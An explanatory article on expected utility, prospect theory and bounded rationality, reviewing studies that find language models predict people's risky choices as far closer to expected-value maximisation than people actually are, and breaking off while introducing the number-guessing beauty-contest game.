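# Why an AI system trained on human text may misjudge how people decide

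## How people decide and how a machine models a decision

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. In its standard form, which mathematicians and economists developed from the eighteenth century onwards, a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option that is best on average. Psychologists have since shown that people often depart from this standard in regular ways. A departure that recurs in the same direction is called a cognitive bias.

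A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. Companies and researchers use these models to advise people, simulate their survey answers and act on their behalf. These uses all depend on some picture of how people decide. If that picture is too tidy, the model will make wrong predictions about what people will do. It will also misjudge what they want, because much of the evidence about people's wishes comes from their choices.

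### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that has a 5% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $5. Someone who cared only about expected value would be equally happy with the ticket or a five-dollar bill.

But a sum of money is worth more to some people than to others. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made the point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that offered an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, so a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 for it. A pauper cannot, because losing 9,000 ducats would ruin him and the second 10,000 would do less for him than the first. Bernoulli's answer was to count utility, a number for how much the chooser values an outcome, in place of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia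 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the rule in this form:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The expected utility of an act A is the sum of P(o | A) × U(o) over its possible outcomes, where P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with an umbrella in hand has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Carrying the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but rates them 4, 2 and 8. For her, carrying the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4, so she should leave it. Knowing what a person will do, or should do, therefore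 requires knowing how much they prefer one outcome to another, as well as which one they prefer.

Why should anyone choose like this? The usual argument rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: faced with any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
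- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still prefers it when each is one prize in a lottery and the rest of the two lotteries is identical.

A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some assignment of utilities. The person need not do sums in their head or be selfish. A parent's utilities, for example, can put a child's life above the parent's own.

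People readily violate the independence axiom, including people who handle risk for a living. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two problems. In the first, the managers chose between a certain $25,000 and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. The bet paid $25,000 if the index fell or gained less than 30 points, nothing if it gained between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it gained more. The certain $25,000 was chosen by 68%. For the second problem, Tversky and Kahneman removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index fell or gained less than 30 points, and changed nothing else. This time, 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. More than half of the managers made both choices, which no assignment of utilities can produce, because the removed payment was the same in both options.

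A result like this refutes expected utility theory as a description of how people choose, but leaves open whether they ought to follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how people ought to choose, though some challengers defend stronger aversion to risk than it allows.

### Deciding with limited thought

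The economist Herbert Simon had raised a different objection in the 1950s, that nobody could carry out the calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he pointed out that the classical chooser must attach a definite payoff to every outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and know the probabilities. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people manage this in any situation of real complexity. His alternative became known as bounded rationality, which means deciding sensibly with the time, information and computing power one has.

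One of Simon's examples is a man selling his house. Offers arrive one after another, and he must accept or refuse each before he hears the next. He decides that $15,000 is acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level, and Simon later named the strategy satisficing. It can greatly reduce the effort of deciding. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 legal sequences of sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game. He cut the number of sequences to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly won positions and checking the opponent's replies to moves that seemed to lead there.

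Simon at first thought people satisfice because they lack the wits to maximise. A later view is that such shortcuts can be a sensible way to save effort. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Strict decision theory requires this person to work out the digit, since it follows from things they already know, but doing so may take more effort than the prize is worth. When the effort of thinking counts, the best policy overall may be one that gives a slightly worse answer for much less effort. Psychologists call this resource rationality, and *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as sacrificing quality to reduce effort. Resource rationality still involves a best choice, but it is a choice of how to use limited thought rather than of which option to take. Simon's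 house-seller optimises neither, and simply follows a rule for when to stop.

### Prospect theory

Limits on thought explain why people might miss the best option, but a forecaster can't use them alone to predict which way people will err. For choices between gambles, the best-known answer is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in *Prospect Theory* (1979) as an alternative to expected utility and revised in 1992. They offered it as a description of how people choose, without claiming that people should choose that way.

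The theory changes the expected-utility sum in two places. First, people value gains and losses measured from a reference point, usually their present position, and not their total wealth. The value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

The exponent below 1 makes each dollar won or lost count for a little less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would typically accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if it could win them about $202.

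Secondly, people do not multiply values by probabilities as they stand. They multiply by decision weights, and for gains the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

This curve is steep near impossibility and near certainty and flatter in between. It raises probabilities below about one third and lowers those above it. The formula for losses is the same, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. When a gamble has several prizes, the 1992 version applies the curve to the chance of winning at least a given prize. This correction keeps the theory from ranking a plainly worse gamble above a better one.

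Two choices illustrate the formulas. The first is between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The weight of 5% is about 0.13, and the value of $100 is 100^0.88, about 57.5, so the gamble scores about 7.6. The sure $5 scores lower, at 5^0.88, about 4.1. The second choice is between a 95% chance of $100 and a sure $95. The weight of 95% is about 0.79, so the gamble scores about 45.6, and the sure money scores higher, at 55.0. By expected value both choices are ties. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the pair either, because a utility curve that flattens as money grows favours the sure sum both times. A curve that steepens favours the gamble both times.

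The preferences reverse when the same amounts are losses. The formulas rank paying $5 for certain above a 5% risk of losing $100, as in buying insurance, and rank a 95% risk of losing $100 above a certain loss of $95. Tversky and Kahneman call the four preferences together the fourfold pattern.

The numbers in these formulas are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three sessions, a computer offered each student a choice between a gamble and a series of sure sums, and the point where the student switched gave the gamble's cash equivalent. The median cash equivalent was $14 for a 5% chance of $100 and $78 for a 95% chance. The fitted curves give about $10 and $77, so the formulas correctly place the first above its expected value of $5 and the second below its expected value of $95, but they understate the appeal of the long shot. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the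 full fourfold pattern. Their answers also varied between sessions, and a student's cash equivalents for the same gambles correlated at only 0.55 on average. A good model has to handle both the systematic distortion and the inconsistency.

Twenty-five students paid a flat fee are weak evidence for constants that researchers still use in models three decades later. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment with higher stakes, in which Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata let students in Beijing earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even with that much reason to think carefully, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that the effort of thinking cannot explain the departures they found. Later estimates of loss aversion are lower. A 2024 meta-analysis, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia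 of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, puts the mean at 1.97 and the median at 1.69, and some experiments with small stakes or repeated choices find no loss aversion in what people choose. Fear also shifts such choices towards safety, and anger shifts them towards risk.

### When a shortcut counts as an error

Calling any of this a bias requires a standard, and psychologists have argued for decades about which one to use. Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics and biases programme compared people's answers with those of probability theory and catalogued the differences. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for reaching a judgement or decision.

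In Kahneman and Tversky's taxi problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a night-time accident identifies the cab as Blue, and tests show that the witness gets colours right 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs the witness would call Blue are Blue, so the chance that the cab was Blue is about 41%. Most people answer 80%, taking the witness's reliability for the answer and ignoring how rare Blue cabs are.

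The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that researchers in this programme mistake useful rules for faults. On his view, called ecological rationality, a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. *Inquiry under bounds*, a philosophical essay on The Brains Blog, makes the general claim that a mental process can be fast and accurate in one setting and slow and inaccurate in another. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared linear regression, the standard statistical method for weighting evidence, with tallying, which counts the cues for and against and gives each the same weight. When data were scarce, tallying often predicted new cases better, because it does not have to estimate weights from the data.

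Other critics challenged the test questions. The taxi answer of 41% is correct only if the witness errs at the same rate on the street as in the test, which a juror might doubt. Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren re-examined the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails due. Any given four tosses are as likely to produce three heads and then a tail as four heads. But people only ever see finite runs of tosses, and in a finite run longer than four, three heads and then a tail is more likely to appear somewhere than four heads in a row.

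Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer that their disagreement was over words, which is partly true. The tallying results concern guesses from scanty data, and they don't justify valuing a ticket at $14 when its odds and prize are printed on it. But printed odds are themselves an unusual setting for a decision. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that the misweighting of probabilities seems to vanish when people learn the odds by sampling outcomes, which supports Gigerenzer's position.

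Some theorists interpret the weighting curve as a mistake about how likely outcomes are. Others, including the economist Peter Wakker, allow that people may know the odds and still prefer to give unlikely outcomes more weight. The difference hardly matters when a machine only has to predict choices, because the pattern is equally regular under both explanations. It matters a great deal when the machine gives advice, because it should correct a mistake but respect a preference, and it can't tell which one is involved just from seeing someone buy a lottery ticket.

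### Random slips and the noisily rational model

Programmers who need a formula for human choice seldom start with prospect theory. They usually start with a simpler one, the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. Liu and colleagues trace the standard version to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959:

P(choose option j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

U_j is the utility of option j, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the options. Better options get higher probabilities but never certainty. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the gap in utility. A gap of zero gives 50% each, a gap of 1 gives the better option 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Many researchers add a sensitivity parameter that multiplies the gap. At zero sensitivity the chooser picks at random, and at very high sensitivity the chooser almost always picks the better option.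 Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) estimate this parameter from language models' choices between gambles in *Sparks of Rationality*.

The model handles occasional mistakes well. A shopper who prefers one brand of coffee to another by 2 units will still pick the other about 12 times in 100, through haste or distraction, but anyone who watches enough of her purchases will see which brand she prefers.

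The model cannot represent a majority that prefers the worse option. Suppose people choose between a ticket with a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $6, and let utility be expected value in dollars. The ticket is worth $5, so the model predicts that people will choose it less than half the time. Raising the sensitivity reduces that share further, while lowering it makes choices more random and moves the share towards one half but never past it. Yet more than half of Tversky and Kahneman's students valued this ticket at $14 or more, which suggests that they would choose it over the $6.

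Putting a better score into the exponential can fix this. Prospect theory scores the ticket at 7.6 and the $6 at 4.8, so the ticket becomes the more likely choice, and the noise accounts for people who prefer the ticket but choose the $6 by mistake. But this works only for biases that someone has already found, measured and written into the score.

### Predicting choices and inferring wishes

Forward prediction runs from a person's situation and goals to their choice. Inverse inference runs the other way, from choices to the goals or beliefs behind them. Liu and colleagues, who use the terms forward and inverse modelling, describe how psychologists connect the two. They take a forward model, normally a noisily rational one, and turn it round with Bayes' rule:

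P(utilities | choice) ∝ P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities)

The last term is what the observer believed beforehand. The term before it comes from the forward model, so any fault in that model carries over into the conclusion about what the person wants.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a colleague prefers tea to coffee by 2 units or coffee to tea by 2 units. The colleague takes tea. A tea-lover would do that 88% of the time and a coffee-lover 12%, so the observer's confidence that the colleague prefers tea rises from 50% to 88%. A second cup of tea raises it to 98%. If one of those cups was a slip, later choices will correct the observer's estimate. But if the colleague prefers coffee and takes tea every morning because it is nearer the door, each cup makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. After ten cups, the observer is almost certain that the colleague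 prefers tea.

Opposite biases in one person can also confuse an observer. Someone who pays $6 for the 5% ticket seems to love risk, but the same person seems to fear it when they take $90 over a 95% chance of $100. An observer who knew the weighting curve would recognize both choices as normal for the same person. This matters outside the laboratory because people rarely write down their utilities, so an assistant has to infer much of what its user values from what the user does.

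### How a language model comes to have a picture of people

A language model learns whatever forward model of human choice it has during training, rather than having one programmed in. Training has two main stages.

In the first stage of training, developers give the program an enormous amount of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue a news story, a quarrel on a forum, or a sentence about what somebody decided to do. However, it learns from what people wrote, which is different from a record of what they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the editing of books and articles, which removes slips and bad arguments, may lead a model to overestimate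 how well people reason, but they did not test this.

Post-training then teaches the base model to answer questions. Developers typically train it further on example answers. They may also ask people to rate or compare its outputs, fit a second program, the reward model, to those judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. For a reasoning model, developers add training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where the model writes out its working at length before it replies. Raters prefer helpful and correct answers, and checkable problems reward correct calculation. Neither kind of training rewards the model for faithfully imitating people who overpay for long-shot bets.

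A researcher can therefore ask a finished model three questions about the $6 ticket: which option the model itself would take, which option most people would take, and, given a description of someone who bought the ticket, what that person wants. A model could choose the $6 by calculation, correctly predict that most people would buy the ticket, and still misjudge what the buyer wants.

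## Predicting which gamble people will take

Liu and colleagues asked five language models from 2024 to forecast nearly ten thousand choices between gambles, then compared the forecasts with what people had chosen. When the models reasoned step by step, their forecasts followed expected value much more closely than people's choices did.

### The gambles and the prompts

The human choices come from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment behind it as the largest on risky choice up to that time. Each problem offers two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem five times each, and the dataset records the share of answers that went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues used 9,831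 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback.

The models had three tasks: to predict which gamble one person would take, to predict the percentage of people who would take each gamble, and to choose a gamble as if they were the participant. Only the third task measures a model's own choices.

Each prompt described two gambling machines, with their payoffs and odds. The model had to answer A or B without explanation in the zero-shot version, and think step by step first in the chain-of-thought version. To get percentages from single-letter answers, Liu and colleagues gave three of the models the zero-shot prompt 15 to 33 times per problem, once for each person who had faced it, and counted the answers. GPT-4o answered the zero-shot prompt once per problem. In a trial on 1,000 problems, repeating the chain-of-thought prompt never changed the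 answer to a problem, so every model answered those prompts once. To save money, the researchers used Claude 3 Opus only for the single-person prediction.

### Forecasts that follow expected value

Liu and colleagues scored the forecasts by correlation and squared error. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts and choices rise and fall together perfectly across the problems, and 0 means they are unrelated. The squared error is the gap between the predicted and actual shares, squared and averaged over the problems, so lower is better.

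The table gives their results for predicting one person's choice. In each cell, the number before the arrow comes from direct answers and the number after it from step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Correlation with people | Squared error against people | Correlation with the expected-value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.128 → 0.197 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.114 → 0.163 | 0.34 → 0.80 |
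| Claude 3 Opus | reasoning only: 0.58 | reasoning only: 0.171 | reasoning only: 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.137 → 0.160 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.199 → 0.164 | 0.28 → 0.94 |

People's choices have a correlation of 0.48 with the expected-value choice, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions of what people would choose. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97 problems out of 100. The human figure appears to count each problem by the option that most people chose. If so, the majority took the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74 problems out of 100. People follow expected value most of the time, but GPT-4o missed nearly all of the exceptions, and multiplying payoffs by probabilities would have given almost the same predictions.

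When GPT-4o reasoned first and then chose as a participant, its choices had a correlation of about 0.93 with the expected-value choice, almost as high as the correlation for its predictions of other people. It therefore predicted that people would choose much as it did.

Telling GPT-4o more about the person made little difference to how closely its predictions followed expected value. Liu and colleagues described the chooser as a woman or a man in one of three age bands, and the correlation with expected value stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 for all six descriptions. GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value less closely when it was asked about a monkey instead of a person. The correlation with expected value fell to 0.87, and the correlation with what people had chosen rose to 0.63, from between 0.53 and 0.55 for the human descriptions.

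A further check, on the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is harder to use. In it, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value after reasoning is about 0.54, which contradicts the main result of 0.94. The figures are also nearly the same as those for GPT-4o's correlation with people, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions went wrong in a different way. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of choice from psychology and economics to them. Plain expected value fitted poorly. The best fit was a flexible model that mixes accurate weighting of probabilities with a second weighting that treats every outcome as equally likely. Under the second weighting, a 5% chance of $100 and a 95% chance of $100 both seem to be worth $50. People also overrate long shots and underrate near-certainties, so this mistake sometimes shifts predictions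 in the same direction as human choices, but it is far cruder. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions mostly treated people as roughly rational and ignored the odds completely in a minority of cases.

### Why reasoning helped on one measure and hurt on the other

Reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but worsened its squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The most likely cause is that a single reasoned answer amounts to a forecast that everyone will choose the same gamble. Suppose 70% of people take gamble A. If a model answers directly 15 times and chooses A nine times, its forecast is 60% and its squared error is 0.01. If it reasons once and answers A, its forecast is 100% and its error is 0.09. If it answers B, its forecast is 0% and its error is 0.49. A model that reasons once can therefore pick the more popular gamble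 more often and still have a larger squared error.

The other models fit this explanation. Both Llama models gave many direct answers per problem, and their squared errors also rose when they reasoned. GPT-4o gave one answer per problem in both conditions, and its error fell from 0.199 to 0.164 with reasoning. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned and then gave a percentage, its error was 0.120, lower than in either single-letter condition. Its correlation with people's choices barely changed, at 0.62.

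Every forecast in the table, even the one with a squared error of 0.120, did worse than answering "50%" to every problem. That would have given a squared error of about 0.05, roughly estimated from the variation in human shares that the published correlations and errors imply. The models too often expected the majority to choose the option with the higher expected value, and they greatly overestimated how much people would agree with each other. A company that used such forecasts to set a price would expect nearly all its customers to switch at one price, when they would actually switch across a wide range of prices.

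### Inferring tastes from candies and electric shocks

Liu and colleagues then tested inverse inference with an experiment that psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published in 2017. Jern and colleagues showed people 47 choices that somebody else made between bags of coloured candy. Every chosen bag contained a particular colour, say black. The participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked black candy.

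Some choices are much more informative than others. We learn nothing about someone's taste if they took the only bag available. If they took a bag with one black candy and left a bag with four candies of other colours, they probably like black a great deal. The noisily rational model leads to the same conclusion. If every candy is worth 1 unit, the model predicts that people will take the single black candy over the four others about 5% of the time. If black is worth 6 units and the rest are worth 1 each, it predicts they will take the black candy 88% of the time. Seeing the choice therefore multiplies the odds that the person strongly likes black, rather than valuing all the colours equally, by about 19.

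In another version, the items were electric shocks, and the chooser had to take one of the sets on offer. Here, taking one shock over two is only weak evidence that the chooser dislikes that shock less than the others, because one shock is better than two even when all are equally unpleasant.

The participants' rankings of the candy choices had a correlation of 0.98 with each of two versions of the rational calculation. One version estimates how much the chooser values the target item, and the other estimates the probability that it is their favourite. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93. The participants interpreted other people's choices almost exactly as if those people chose rationally, even though they don't choose rationally themselves.

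Liu and colleagues gave the models the same 47 choices. GPT-4-Turbo could not rank them all at once, so the researchers had each model compare all 1,081 pairs and ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. They also shuffled the colours, the bags and the order of the choices, to make it harder for a model to repeat published results from its training text. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation with the human rankings of 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. Without reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, reached only 0.66 and 0.53 even with reasoning.

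For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to the human ranking than to either rational calculation, the better of which scored 0.74. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models and the participants may share a rule of thumb that the calculations leave out.

Because of this agreement, people asked whether a model's answers seem human may miss its mistakes. For example, a developer might build simulated customers and have testers read the transcripts. The simulated customers turn down the 5% ticket and take the $6, explaining that the ticket is worth only $5. The testers find this convincing because they expect a sensible stranger to do the same, but sales records would show many strangers buying the ticket. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people made this kind of mistake. They underestimated how cautious others would be where people tend to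 be cautious, and how daring others would be where people tend to be daring. A tester who did the same would err in the same direction as the model.

It is unknown how far the testers would be fooled. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to forecast the choices13k gambles, so the models may overestimate rationality more than people do, or less. The candy experiment compares one set of guesses with another and does not measure what the chooser really liked. Someone who takes one black candy over four others very probably does like black candy, so the rational reading may well be correct there. The 0.97 shows that GPT-4o and the participants interpret simple choices alike, but not that either would misinterpret them. None of the 47 choices involved a bias that could have misled them.

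Liu and colleagues propose two separate aims for alignment. Some models would match what people expect of a good decision-maker, and these should lose human habits such as accepting a worse decision to save effort. Others would match what people do, for use in simulations, and should keep those habits. This works for a model that only calculates or only simulates, but it is less helpful for one acting as a financial adviser, which has to calculate well and also foresee that the client will panic and sell.

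### Whether the test was fair

The prompt may have pushed the models towards predicting choices by expected value. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to compare averages. It also left out the feedback and the five repetitions that the participants had. People choose differently when they learn from outcomes, so the models had to predict the results without information about two of the experiment's main features.

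The payment rule can also make expected value a misleading benchmark, though only for gambles that include losses. According to the prompt, the chooser would receive 10% of the machine's payout as a bonus, or nothing if the payout was negative. Take a choice between losing $5 for certain and tossing a coin to win $10 or lose $30. The certain loss has the higher expected value, at −$5 against −$10. But it pays no bonus, while the coin toss gives an even chance of a $1 bonus with no risk of losing money. Somebody who wanted the most money should therefore toss the coin, but that choice would count as a mistake under the expected-value benchmark.

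A different prompt would probably have changed the numbers, but the pull towards expected value also appears in other experiments. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) compares GPT-4o's valuations of the gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment with the original students' valuations. With few exceptions, GPT-4o's answers equalled the expected value. It valued a 5% chance of $100 at $5 and a 50% chance at $50, while the median student valued them at $14 and $36. This experiment used different gambles and a different question, but it asked GPT-4o for its own valuations, not for predictions about people.

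A more basic objection is that expected value is a narrow standard of rational choice, as the case of Bernoulli's pauper illustrates. Caution can be sensible, and a forecast that ignores it will be wrong about sensible people too. "More indifferent to risk" therefore describes the models' predictions more accurately than "more rational than we really are."

The objection has less force for small gambles. Suppose someone with $50,000 follows Bernoulli's formula, in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth already held. An even chance of $25 is worth less than a cent below its expected value of $12.50 to that person. Expected utility and expected value therefore imply practically the same choices for small gambles, and sensible aversion to risk can't explain why the median student in 1992 gave up $14 of a $50 gamble. The two can differ a great deal for a mortgage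 or a pension, where a model can't predict choices without information about the person's wealth and attitude to risk. In either case, the models still failed to predict the choices participants made.

The gambles also differ from most decisions outside a laboratory because people are told the odds. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 choices between lotteries described only in words. In their example, one option pays 1 for certain, and the other pays 5 with a probability of 23% and otherwise 2. The second always pays more, but the text described the first as an option that "may seem appealing for its consistency" and the second as one for risk-takers who seek excitement. Choosing the first is reasonable on that description. Without numbers, a model can't calculate expected value, so it can't make quite the same mistake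 that Liu and colleagues measured, but it can still misread how people respond to the wording.

About 31 people made each of these choices, for real bonuses. Marantz and Plonsky had models choose in the participants' place, then fitted a statistical correction that turned the models' answers into predicted shares, with a squared error of 0.017. When they instead trained GPT-4o on 900 of the problems and tested it on the other 100, the error was 0.012, and the model predicted the more popular lottery 87% of the time. These errors are not comparable with those on choices13k, because the problems differ and the correction removes much of the overconfidence. But they suggest that an ordinary model's choices can help predict people's choices once calibrated against real data.

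### Training on real choices

Training on human choices also works for numerical gambles. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, took Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and trained it on about nine-tenths of the choices13k problems. They tested it on the rest. Two versions learned to state the human percentages directly. A third had to write out its reasoning first and then give a forecast. For each training problem it produced 12 attempts, and each coherent forecast earned a reward of

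R = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

A forecast of 60% when 70% of people took the gamble therefore earned 0.9. Training then made the better attempts more likely.

All three versions ended with a squared error of about 0.015, around a tenth of GPT-4-Turbo's error when it reasoned before answering in Liu and colleagues' test. The prompts and the selection of problems differ, so the ratio is only rough. Zhu and colleagues report an error of 0.020 for a version of prospect theory with a neural network added and 0.011 for the best specialised model. Both of these models work from the numbers rather than a description in words.

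The version that reasoned step by step did as well as the two that did not, so such reasoning need not lead a model to predict that people will maximise expected value. After training, its reasoning still compared expected values but referred more often to psychological factors and biases. Zhu and colleagues also trained a copy on artificial choices that always maximised expected value, and its written reasoning changed to match those choices. A model with 7 billion parameters, small even when it was released, can therefore learn to predict people's choices accurately if it is rewarded for doing so. This makes lack of capacity an unlikely explanation for the 2024 results, but edited training text remains a possible one.

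Such training requires a record of human choices. Thousands of people have chosen between printed gambles, but no comparable record exists for most decisions that an assistant might be asked to predict. The success on choices13k comes from a test on the same kind of problems as those in training, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on gambles would also predict who buys travel insurance.

### Newer models

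The best recent evidence concerns the choices models make themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between gambles. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payouts from each gamble without stating the odds. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options, turned gains into losses and varied the kind of explanation they asked for, giving a total of 324 questions per model.

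The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as a pure maximiser of expected value would, with correlations between their choices and the maximiser's of 0.86 to 1. For ordinary conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that correlation was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. Neither group closely matched people's choices. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

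Ge and colleagues attribute the split to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared open models that exist in two versions, such as Qwen-2.5-7B and its mathematical counterpart, and found that the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. The order of the options, and whether the prompt described gains or losses, also affected conversational models much more than reasoning models or people. So a model that departs from expected value isn't necessarily more human, because it may depart in ways that people don't.

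When they had to work from lists of past payouts instead of printed odds, all the leading models moved away from expected value, the conversational ones dramatically, whereas the human participants moved towards it. A model that happened to match people on printed odds would probably have stopped matching them when the format changed.

The figure of 0.14 for people should be treated with caution because all 324 questions come from just three pairs of gambles. In one pair, the options are a 33% chance of $100 and a 34% chance of $96. Their expected values are $33.00 and $32.64, so choosing the second gives up 36 cents on average. Ge and colleagues attribute the low human figure to their selection of gambles. The much larger choices13k dataset, where the corresponding figure is 0.48, is a better guide to how people choose. The parameters that Ge and colleagues fitted to the human choices are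 even less certain. Two versions of prospect theory fit those choices about equally well, but under one the participants have much the same attitude to risk as the models and are just less consistent, while under the other they are extremely risk-averse.

Ge and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with the 2024 results, in which GPT-4o, a conversational model, chose almost entirely by expected value when it reasoned first. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues told the model to think before it answered, while Ge and colleagues asked for "A" or "B" plus a brief explanation, which encourages the model to choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order matters.

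Later models show the same tendency as Ge and colleagues' reasoning models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure sum in 99.2% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and in 2.6% when it had the lower. The figures were 83.5% and 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 82.9% and 53.6% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. When the expected values were equal, GPT-5.2 tended to choose the sure sum, gambling only 28% of the time.

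Language models do not act like rational calculators in every experiment. In a betting task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini models were more averse to risk than people, and the other models were less averse than people. All the models distorted probabilities more than the human participants did, treating likely events as even more likely and unlikely events as even less likely. Prospect theory describes the opposite distortion.

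These findings don't show whether newer models still predict people badly, since a model's predictions of people's choices can differ from its own choices. A limited search of preprints found no repeat of Liu and colleagues' prediction task on models from 2025 or 2026, so their figures describe systems that are now two years old. The closest study is *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), which gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini, the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict those participants' choices in a series of lotteries. Both models' predictions were further from the real choices in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

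Results from a related task give some reason to think the problem persists. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models' judgements of games with human judgements and with the payoffs that game theory predicts. GPT-5 matched game theory more closely than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, but matched people less closely. Instructions could move o3 closer to optimal play, but getting GPT-5 to imitate a novice was harder.

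## Guessing how far other people think ahead

The right bid at an auction, unlike the right choice between gambles, depends on what the other bidders will pay. Economists study such decisions with a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a stated fraction of the average, often two thirds, wins. Economists also call it the beauty contest, because John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick.

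### Levels of reasoning

Players who ignore everyone else and pick at random will average 50. Economists call this level 0. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In general, a player at level k picks

50 × (2/3)^k

The chosen number falls below 1 at level 10 and approaches 0 at higher levels. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by being the only one to switch.

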